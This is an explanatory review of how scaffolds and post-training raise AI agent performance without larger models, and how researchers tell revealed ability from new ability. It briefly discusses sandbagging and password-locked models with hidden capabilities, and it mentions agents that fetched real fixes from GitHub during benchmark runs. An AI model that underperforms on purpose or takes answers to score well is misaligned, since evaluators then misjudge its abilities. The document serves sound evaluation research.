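# Jumps in AI agency from scaffolding and reinforcement-learning post-training

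## What is a jump in expressed agency, and how could it be told from new ability?

An AI agent is a language model coupled to software that lets it act. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next command. Agents get better when developers train larger models on more text, which is slow and expensive. They have also got better, sometimes abruptly, when developers kept the model the same size and changed the software around it, or trained it further on a comparatively small budget. These improvements raise the question of whether the model could have done the task all along or gained a new ability from the change.

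A jump in expressed agency is hard to tell from new ability partly because developers tend to change several things at once. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) describes how engineers noticed around Christmas 2025 that agents had started to work. Lukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the Transformer (the architecture behind current language models), recalled that new software, some new post-training and new pretrained models arrived together. He called the result a "big jump which is not that easy to pin down".

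### Base model, post-training, scaffold

A base model is a network that has only been through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. OpenAI's GPT-3 is the classic example.

Post-training covers all training after that point. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration of its effect using HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, each with unit tests (small programs that check whether the code works). With one attempt per problem, a 12-billion-parameter GPT model solved none. Codex, made by training models of this family on another 100 billion tokens of public code, solved 28.8%. Further training on correctly written standalone functions raised that to 37.7%. Much post-training now uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which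 the model attempts tasks and an automatic check of the result, such as a unit test, supplies the reward.

The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) set out the basic loop. They froze the weights of PaLM-540B, a Google model, and gave it a small Wikipedia tool with three commands: "search" returns the first five sentences of an article, "lookup" finds the next sentence containing a given string, and "finish" submits an answer. Suppose the question is which of two people was born earlier. The model writes a line of reasoning (it needs both birth dates) and then a search command. The software runs the search and pastes the sentences into the model's context. The model reads them, reasons again, searches for the other person, and submits a name. The loop lets the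 system answer questions about facts the model never memorised, without any change to the model itself.

### What a system does and what it could do

Expressed agency is how well and how persistently a system is observed to pursue multi-step tasks in a given setup. Latent competence is ability the model has that its current prompts, tools or training do not bring out. Elicitation is any effort to bring it out, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what better elicitation would have shown. A jump in expressed agency is a large rise in observed performance, whatever its cause, with little or no increase in the scale of the underlying model.

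Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, draw a similar distinction between exhibiting a capability and merely possessing it. They also note that a model may perform badly for reasons other than lack of skill. In the extreme case, sandbagging, it deliberately performs below its ability. A more ordinary reason is giving up too early. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read transcripts of failed agent runs and attributed 8 of 31 failures by GPT-4, and 16 of 32 by OpenAI's later reasoning model o1, to abandoning the task too early. (The o1 failures came from harder tasks, so the counts do not show that it gave up more readily.) An agent's stopping is weak evidence that it could not have continued. Expressed agency depends on both ability and inclination, and a score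 alone does not separate them.

### Two yardsticks

The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. To estimate it, Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on software tasks, ran each AI agent about eight times per task, and fitted a curve:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds on the tasks tested, and o3, from early 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Horizons for 80% success were 4 to 6 times shorter. The method measures a model together with its scaffold, so a better scaffold can lengthen the horizon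 without any change to the model.

Compute-equivalent gain expresses an improvement in terms of training compute. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) define it as C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model and C′ is the estimated compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the enhanced model's score. A gain of 5 means the enhancement improved the benchmark score as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. One of their cases is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain exceeds 20. The fine-tuning used roughly 0.1% as much compute as pretraining.

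The ratio applies only to the benchmark used to measure it and can be badly misleading as a general measure of progress. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and no gain on many other language benchmarks. Many of their figures are lower bounds because they worked from other researchers' published results.

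### Testing for latent competence: many samples

Neither measure distinguishes existing ability from new ability. Researchers try to distinguish them in three main ways, and the simplest is to have the unchanged model attempt a task many times. If any of the attempts is correct, the model could already produce a correct solution.

The usual statistic is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Suppose someone runs the model n times on a problem and c of the runs succeed. There are C(n, k) ways to pick a batch of k runs, and C(n−c, k) of those batches contain only failures. So

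pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

which one then averages over all problems. With n = 10, c = 1 and k = 5 there are 252 possible batches, of which 126 miss the lone success, and pass@5 is 0.5. There is a tempting shortcut: estimate the success rate as 1 in 10 and compute 1 − 0.9⁵, which gives 0.41. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the estimator, show that the shortcut is biased (on average it comes out too low).

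Repeated sampling can raise scores substantially. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct inside a fixed coding scaffold on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. One agent run per issue solved 15.9% of them. With 250 runs per issue, at least one run succeeded on 56%. Each run averaged 9.9 steps, according to *More Bang for the Buck* (2026). Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% on the MATH benchmark with one sample to 57% with 10,000.

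Some of Pythia's 57% on MATH is probably luck, because the model had 10,000 tries at a short numerical answer and Brown and colleagues checked only the final answer. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Pass@k* that pass@k tends to 1 as k grows whenever the probability of success is above zero. Their starting model reached 100% with 8,192 attempts on a set of probability problems that had only 30 distinct answers. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison for the same reason. Dragoi and colleagues propose instead counting the problems on which at least a fraction τ of attempts succeed. Averaged over five mathematical tasks, their starting model met that threshold on 14.9% of problems at τ = 0.2 and on 1.1% at τ = 0.8.

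The test also depends on the checker. *More Bang for the Buck* notes that for 34 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite issues, the unit tests do not always give the same result on the same code. Where no checker exists, a correct answer among the samples may be useless. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The success rate of standard methods for picking the right sample rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

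GPT models stayed near 0% on HumanEval even with 100 attempts per problem. It is fair to conclude that they lacked the skill, because Chen and colleagues also found that starting from a pretrained GPT gave no better result than training on the code from scratch, so the code data apparently supplied it. In general, however, zero successes in k attempts shows only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 3/k. For 128 attempts that is 2.3%, so a model that never succeeds could still have a real but unreliable ability.

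### Testing for latent competence: light training

Bringing out a skill that a model already has should take much less data than teaching it a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues studied dormant skills by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, then tried to recover the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Reinforcement learning, which requires a way to grade answers but no good demonstrations, often worked too.

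Recovery was poorer when the demonstrations were often wrong or when the model could not imitate them well. So if light training fails to bring out an ability, the model may still have it. Success is also ambiguous, except in experiments where someone planted the ability beforehand, because the training may have quickly taught the model a new skill.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) try to settle that ambiguity by measuring how much the model had to learn. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss, in bits, on the i-th training answer just before it trains on that answer, and let L be its average loss on fresh answers after training. The excess description length is the sum of (ℓᵢ − L) over all training examples. Two models could have the same score before training and still differ widely on this measure. In an invented example where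 L is 0.1 bits, a model whose loss is 3 bits on the first answer and 0.1 on each later one has absorbed 2.9 bits, so it needed to learn very little. A model whose excess averages 1 bit over 10,000 examples has absorbed 10,000 bits, which looks like learning a new ability.

A model may improve sharply just from learning the test's answer format, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer itself. Still, *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can unlock a large part of a model's best performance, and *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the gap to full fine-tuning. It is hard to see how such small changes could contain a complex skill.

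### Testing for latent competence: a better prompt or tool

A prompt changes no weights, so an ability that appears under a new prompt must already have been in the model, unless the prompt supplied it. Greenblatt and colleagues illustrate this exception with translation from French. Telling the model to act as a professional translator is a fair test of its existing ability, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the meanings of the words.

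In practice, expressed agency is hard to separate from new ability. The ReAct prompts contained worked examples, and *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance on a household text game to how closely those examples resembled the task, rather than to the interleaving of reasoning with action. Tools make the separation harder still, because a search engine supplies facts the model did not have, while the model decides to search and chooses what to search for. Failing to elicit a behavior is only weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, since a prompt nobody has tried might elicit it.

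Researchers disagree about what "latent" covers. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses the word only for abilities that prompting or steering can bring out, and counts any ability that needs explicit training as absent. Under that definition, a skill that appears only after training on one demonstration was absent before. The broader usage, which counts such a skill as latent, seems better suited to safety questions, because anyone who can fine-tune a model can supply one demonstration.

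### Why a smooth gain can look like a jump

Agents work in sequences of steps, and the arithmetic of sequences explains much of the confusion. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then p²⁰. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same assumptions to derive a horizon, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s, which equals ln(s)/ln(p).

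| Reliability per step | Success on a 20-step task | Average attempts per success | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | about 1,050,000 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 87 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 12% | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| 95% | 36% | 2.8 | 13.5 |
| 99% | 82% | 1.2 | 69 |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 50% to 80% is a large improvement, but it barely changes the score on a test of whole tasks. A rise from 95% to 99% more than doubles success on the whole task, even though it looks like a small, late gain on a test of single steps. As *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out, the horizon grows roughly as the inverse of the error rate when errors are already rare, so cutting errors from 2% to 1% lengthens it from 34 steps to 69. The model need not gain a new skill at any point in this process.

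Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, apply the argument to reinforcement learning. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 70%, the model solves the problem 17% of the time. Training that improved each step can therefore look as if it created the ability to do the task. They tested this by training models only on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then giving them problems of two to five operations. Success rates on the longer problems correlated with the product of the step accuracies, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

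Wang and colleagues conclude that the capability is new, because a model that fails despite exhaustive sampling does not have it. In the wider dispute, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) finds every reasoning path already in the base model, while *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains even at pass@256. But Wang and colleagues' own example shows that their conclusion depends on how many attempts count as exhaustive. At a success rate of 0.24%, all 128 attempts in a run fail about 73% of the time, whereas some 1,200 attempts would produce at least one success with 95% probability. The number of attempts matters even more in the 20-step task. With 250 runs, the budget Brown and colleagues used, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time has a 94% chance of completing the task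 at least once. A model at 50% per step would do so in only about one such experiment out of 4,200, so its ability is "latent" only in the sense that it would appear if someone paid for an impractical number of attempts.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, build this into their definitions. They define a model's accessible support as what it can produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. The budget matters because a language model gives some nonzero probability to a vast range of texts, which makes asking what it could produce in principle close to useless. Training that makes behaviours within the accessible support more frequent is elicitation, and training that enlarges it is creation. They also separate rare successes that more sampling would find from successes behind a "barrier", a series of unlikely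 intermediate steps. Under the arithmetic above, these differ in degree, and the line between them depends on the budget.

Real agents can do worse or better than these assumptions predict. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns and found that accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because models that see their own earlier mistakes make more. (Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect.) Steps also differ in difficulty. A constant error rate would make the 80% horizon about 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured a difference of 4 to 6 times. Agents can also notice and repair errors. Kwa and colleagues attributed 12 of 31 failures by GPT-4 to repeating an action that had already failed, but only 2 of 32 failures by o1. Recovery has the same effect as a lower error rate. An agent that makes errors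 on 5% of its steps but repairs four out of five of them has an effective reliability of 99% per step. This raises its success rate on the 20-step task from 36% to 82%, even though it is no better at getting a step right the first time.

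## How much does performance change when only the scaffold changes?

A scaffold can help an agent repair its errors, so a new scaffold could in principle produce a jump with no change to the model. Researchers measure the size of such jumps by running one model on the same set of tasks in several scaffolds. The differences they find range from undetectable to nearly 50 percentage points.

### SWE-agent and the gain over retrieval

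Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave an influential early demonstration in *SWE-agent*. They used SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real issues from open-source Python projects, in which a system has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The standard method at the time was retrieval alone. Software pasted files that seemed relevant to the issue into the prompt, and the model wrote a fix in one go, without being able to open another file or run anything. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of the issues this way, and the best model solved 3.8%.

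SWE-agent put GPT-4 Turbo in a loop and gave it commands suited to a language model. The file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, the search command returned short lists of matches, and the edit command rejected changes that introduced syntax errors. With this scaffold, the same model solved 12.5% of the issues.

About half of this gain came from the loop. On SWE-bench Lite, the 300-issue subset, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% with retrieval, 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with SWE-agent. SWE-agent therefore scored 15 points higher than retrieval and 7 points higher than the ordinary command line. In nearly every later study, the size of the gain also depends on which baseline is used.

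### Evidence for large effects

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard records the accuracy and cost of models on agent benchmarks, usually in one scaffold built for the benchmark and one general-purpose scaffold. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) used its data on 18 models to test whether scaffolds or models matter more. They converted each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)), which gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, and predicted it with a regression on the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost. This baseline explained about 52% of the variance. Adding a term for each scaffold improved the fit more than adding a term for each model.

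In some cases a specialist scaffold matched the generalist scaffold's accuracy for about a hundredth of the price, a saving that Gundlach and colleagues compare to two years of falling AI prices. Switching scaffolds also changed how the models ranked on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The rank correlation between two scaffolds (Kendall's τ) was 0.17, which means that about 58% of model pairs kept the same order, or (1 + 0.17)/2. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the rankings mostly stayed the same.

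These results depend heavily on the leaderboard's generalist scaffold, in which the model acts only by writing Python. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that another baseline could have made the specialist scaffolds look much better or worse. The generalist suits some benchmarks badly. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites leaderboard scores on a set of 50 software issues, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 points. With 50 tasks, a gap of 34 points is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it could equally be explained by a poor generalist or an excellent SWE-agent.

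In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled experiment with preregistered hypotheses. Five models attempted 139 GAIA questions three times each in three scaffolds. The first was a plain ReAct loop. In the planner-executor scaffold, the model wrote a plan without using tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt. The planner-actor-rater scaffold added a reviewer that could send the work back.

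The largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions (GAIA's Level 2). It answered 56% of them in ReAct and 84% in planner-actor-rater. That comparison leaves out attempts that crashed because Anthropic's web-fetching service returned an error code the software could not read. If the crashes count as failures, the 84% falls to 70% and the gap to 14 points. The crashes affected only Claude models in the two structured scaffolds. Leaving them out is fair if the questions involved were no harder than the rest, but questions that require fetching awkward web pages may well be harder. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

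The ReAct agent also used different tools, with a web browser instead of the search tool and text editor in the other two scaffolds. Tools are part of a scaffold, so the difference in performance is still a scaffold effect, but it can't be attributed to planning and review alone. The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, so tools can't explain differences between them. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 43% of the harder questions in planner-actor-rater and 22% in planner-executor, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in planner-executor, with 86% compared to 75%. For Opus, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the differences between these two scaffolds were small enough to be due to chance.

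*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven complete products instead of simple loops, including Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and open-source alternatives such as OpenCode and Goose. Ten models attempted 274 office and software tasks, which were graded with partial credit. For nine of the models, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points out of 100. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. In the transcripts that the researchers inspected, Qwen made 68 calls to a file-reading tool that Goose does not have, while other models read text files through the command line.

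Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, and subtracting the worst of seven scores from the best exaggerates the typical difference. In a better test, they picked a scaffold for each model using some of the tasks and scored that choice on the others. Compared with using one scaffold for every model, this changed average scores by at most 0.14 points and raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. Matching scaffolds to models therefore seems to add little once a user avoids the bad pairings.

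*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a large spread between scaffolds for a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. On 67 multilingual workplace tasks, graded from 0 to 1, Opus scored 0.923 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex. GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, scored between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four scaffolds tested. Each score comes from the best of three runs, so small gaps mean little. Opus's lower score in Codex seems partly due to unreliability. Taking the best of three attempts at each task raised its score to 0.786 in Codex but only to 0.927 in Claude Code, which narrowed the gap from 0.225 to 0.141.

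### Evidence for small effects

If polished commercial scaffolds were much better than simple ones, tests in simple scaffolds would understate what agents can do. In February 2026 METR, the research organisation behind the time-horizon measurements of Kwa and colleagues, checked its own results for this problem. It compared Claude Opus 4.5's performance in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5's in Codex and Triframe. In Triframe, METR's own scaffold, copies of the model propose several actions, other copies rate them, and the software carries out the highest-rated one.

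METR then recomputed the time horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code had the longer horizon in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither scaffold was clearly better. Codex had the longer horizon in only 14.5%, so it looked somewhat worse than Triframe, though the difference was not statistically significant. Preliminary tests suggested that each model did better in the simple scaffold METR chose for it than in the other simple scaffold, so the baselines were not weak.

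The test could have missed a moderate benefit. Claude Code and Codex are designed for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. METR also describes its connections to the two products as rough. It had worried that Claude Code needed more tokens, but quadrupling the budget to 32 million barely changed the horizon. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might use the Codex scaffold much better. METR doubts that switching models would more than double the horizon, but a doubling would still be a large effect.

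Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) compared scaffolds on many more tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They ran three open-weight models on 642 software issues in mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line, and in Pi and OpenCode, which add tools for reading, searching and editing. GLM-5.3's scores differed by 0.9 points across the three scaffolds and Kimi K3's by 1.7. Inkling solved 91.6% in OpenCode and 84.1% in Pi. Differences between tasks explained 31.7% of the variance in success, differences between models 2.65% and differences between scaffolds 0.29%. Most of the rest was variation between runs.

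The scaffold's 0.29% share of the variance understates its effect. Each outcome is a pass or a fail, so results vary widely within each scaffold, and even a substantial difference between averages explains little of the variance. If two scaffolds solved 40% and 60% of tasks, the scaffold would explain only 4% of it. Here the average score was about 94%, and the 0.29% share corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 points between scaffolds, compared with about 3.9 points between models. The scaffold's effect is still small, but the high scores left little room for a larger one.

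Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, reached a similar conclusion about success on harder tasks. They ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work. Success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 2 points for Qwen 3.6 Plus and by 0 to 8 for MiniMax M2.5. Qwen used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, a roughly 40-fold difference.

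The 40-fold figure is probably inflated. Vats and Golev took Goose's count from a single total reported by Goose, whereas the count for OpenCode explicitly includes stored text that is resent at every step. Goose's total averages about 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low for an agent that resends its growing conversation each time. In Harness-Bench, OpenCode used between 0.8 and 3.7 times as many tokens as Goose, depending on the model.

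### Which differences are larger than chance?

Two runs of the same agent rarely solve exactly the same tasks. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this variation by running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode and repeating many of the runs unchanged. They used SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of 500 software issues. On the 45 hardest, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, as did changing the scaffold, while changing the model affected 26%.

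An apparent scaffold effect can show up in one run but not another. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 easier issues, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.024). Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Small task sets can hide real effects. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while a test with 445 tasks would detect a difference of 5 points about 80% of the time. Vats and Golev used 50 tasks, so their results don't rule out differences of 10 points or more.

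The table shows some of the differences researchers found when they compared scaffolds on the same tasks and calculated an interval. The intervals from Liu and Han are 90%, and the others are 95%. For Opus, crashed attempts count as failures.

| Model and tasks | Comparison | Difference (points) | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, GAIA Level 2 | Planner-actor-rater over ReAct | 14 | 6 to 22 | Starace |
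| Claude Haiku 4.5, GAIA Level 2 | Planner-actor-rater over planner-executor | 20 | 12 to 29 | Starace |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA Level 2 | Planner-executor over planner-actor-rater | 11 | 4 to 19 | Starace |
| Inkling, SWE-Bench Pro V2 | OpenCode over Pi | 7.5 | 4.7 to 10.2 | Dan and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3, SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Pi over mini-SWE-agent | 0.9 | −0.9 to 2.8 | Dan and colleagues |
| MiniMax M2.5, Terminal-Bench Pro | OpenCode over Goose | 8 | 0 to 18 | Vats and Golev |
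| Qwen3.8-27B, 445 issues | Claude Code over OpenCode | 7.9 | 4.8 to 10.9 | Liu and Han |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45 hard issues | OpenCode over mini-SWE-agent | 14 | 7 to 23 | Liu and Han |
| Average of four models, 445 issues | Claude Code over mini-SWE-agent | 0.2 | −0.9 to 1.2 | Liu and Han |

The results for Haiku, Inkling and Qwen are secure, as is the one for Opus, with the reservation about tools. Gemini's result would only just remain significant after correcting for the ten comparisons that Starace made between the same two scaffolds. DeepSeek's 14-point difference is less certain than its interval suggests, because it was the largest of 21 differences on the hard issues and the same two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart on the other 445 issues. Qwen's 39-point drop in Goose has no interval, but on 274 tasks it is far too large to be chance.

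Claude Code is an elaborate commercial product and mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, yet the average difference between them on these tasks is near zero, and even a 2-point difference can be ruled out. OpenCode leads with one model and trails with another, which suggests that the well-supported effects are specific to particular pairings of model and scaffold, and that no scaffold is better for every model.

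### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from which models and scaffolds they compare. Zhang and colleagues compared a full scaffold, which had retries, compression of long conversations and checks on the output, with a deliberately minimal one that had none of these. On 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, the full scaffold raised the scores of three models by 8.5 to 13 points. Switching between the models within one scaffold changed the score by only 2.5 to 5 points, but the models had been chosen because they were close together on a leaderboard, which kept this difference small. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for eight models in four established scaffolds: the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects. Neither result generalizes well to other agents, since a researcher can shrink either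 effect by choosing similar models or similar scaffolds.

A poor adapter between a scaffold and a benchmark can also make the scaffold look bad. Liu and Han cite a case from Claw-SWE-Bench in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Web access can distort scores too. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of trials, so a scaffold with better web tools could have scored higher by finding the answer. They cut the agents off from the internet, as did Dan and colleagues.

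It is less clear whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76). On SWE-Bench Pro V2, only the weakest of the three models had a large spread across scaffolds. But a model that already solves 97% of tasks has little room to improve, and a small difference in points can be a large relative difference in failures. Kimi K3 failed on 26 of the 642 tasks in Pi and on 15 in OpenCode, a difference of 1.7 points but over 40% fewer failures. With nine comparisons in the study, this difference could be chance.

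Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Among the Claude models, leaving out crashed attempts, this held on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus on the easier questions, and 26, 22 and 28 on the harder ones. *Beyond the Model* (2026) likewise finds that on ProgramBench, a newer and more complex coding benchmark, only the latest models consistently do better in an elaborate scaffold than in mini-SWE-agent. A strong model may gain little from its scaffold on tasks it already does well and a lot on tasks near the limit of its ability.

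Training can make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when run in another, while the original models' scores varied far less between scaffolds. Qwen's repeated requests for a tool that Goose lacks would fit this explanation. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may train Claude inside Claude Code, which could explain why the two did so well together on one of their benchmarks, but they cannot confirm this from their data.

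However, a developer's own scaffold is not always the best one for its models. In PolyWorkBench, GPT-5.5 scored higher in Hermes, an independent open-source scaffold, than in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 4.7 did as well in Hermes as in Claude Code. Liu and Han estimated that Claude Code gave the later Opus 5.5 an advantage of 0 to 4 points on the easier issues, and found no advantage on the 45 hardest. The risk that a model will do poorly in an unfamiliar scaffold seems more serious than the risk of losing any advantage from the developer's own.

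The studies also differ in whether they account for cost. The regression by Gundlach and colleagues holds cost constant, so a scaffold that reaches the same accuracy for less money counts as better. The variance shares from Dan and colleagues cover only success, although in their experiment Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, for almost the same score. Liu and Han found that GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. For Claude Opus 5.5 on the same 45 hard issues, the scaffolds' costs differed by less than 10%.

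Token use differs between scaffolds because an agent sends the whole conversation so far to the model at every step. The standing instructions and tool descriptions alone take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. A scaffold with short instructions can still use more tokens if the model needs more steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and it used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent. Using more tokens does not reliably improve results. Liu and Han cite a test in which Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran the same model in 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold. Token use nearly doubled over those releases, but the model's score did not rise significantly.

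Lower cost can still let an agent complete more tasks. If a scaffold halves the cost of a run, the same budget pays for two attempts. On a task that the agent completes half the time, two independent attempts produce at least one success 75% of the time, and a reliable check can pick it out. A comparison based on one attempt per task would show no difference in success rate between the two scaffolds.

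## Does a scaffold reveal ability or add it?

A change of scaffold can raise a model's score by tens of points, but the score alone is not enough to tell where the extra points came from. Some scaffolds remove an obstacle, such as a confusing tool format, that kept the model from using an ability it already had. Others do part of the work. A language model computes each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before producing that token. A scaffold can call the model thousands of times, store the answers and choose the next question, so the combination may solve problems that the model cannot solve in one pass.

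### What a scaffold supplies

Giving a model commands it can use mostly removes an obstacle to using abilities it already has. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) ran Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 34.6% of the issues when run in Qwen Code, a scaffold made for Qwen models, but only 3.8% in OpenAI's Codex. It could evidently fix about a third of the issues, but Codex's unfamiliar conventions for issuing commands and submitting changes prevented it from fixing most of those.

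A scaffold can also give a model information along with the commands. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The model's success at fetching and placing two objects rose from 17.1% to 61.0% when the scaffold provided fuller tool descriptions, a list of the tools usable at each step and a note of what the model was carrying. The list came from the game's simulator, so the scaffold supplied facts the model would otherwise have had to discover by trial and error.

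The value of feedback depends largely on whether an error message reaches the model at all. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, compared runs of the same models on the same command-line tasks in two scaffolds, OpenHands and Pi. The models initiated the response to 180 of 192 failures, and when they diagnosed or patched the problem, they fixed it 116 times out of 133. But Pi's command line has no default time limit, and across two benchmarks 34 runs hung on a final command that never returned. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating a failing action. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them because the model Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had finished its design but before it had written any code, and the same design passed in two other scaffolds. In these cases the scaffold blocked a skill the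 model already had. Running the code is different, because the computer carries out a calculation that the model could at best approximate by reading the program.

Storing text outside the context window lets a model do work that would not otherwise fit. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write Olympiad proofs, in a scaffold that made 40 calls to the model. The model wrote 27 proofs independently, then merged them in threes until one remained. The full record was about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times the model's context window. Each merging call included only the proofs being merged, and the scaffold stored the rest.

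Search with checking is a mixed case. The model writes every candidate, so repeated sampling might have found the same solution, but the checker may add information the model lacks. In one of Gai and colleagues' experiments, the scaffold sampled 16 candidates for the next step of an arithmetic problem and compared each with the correct working, so the checker supplied much of the answer.

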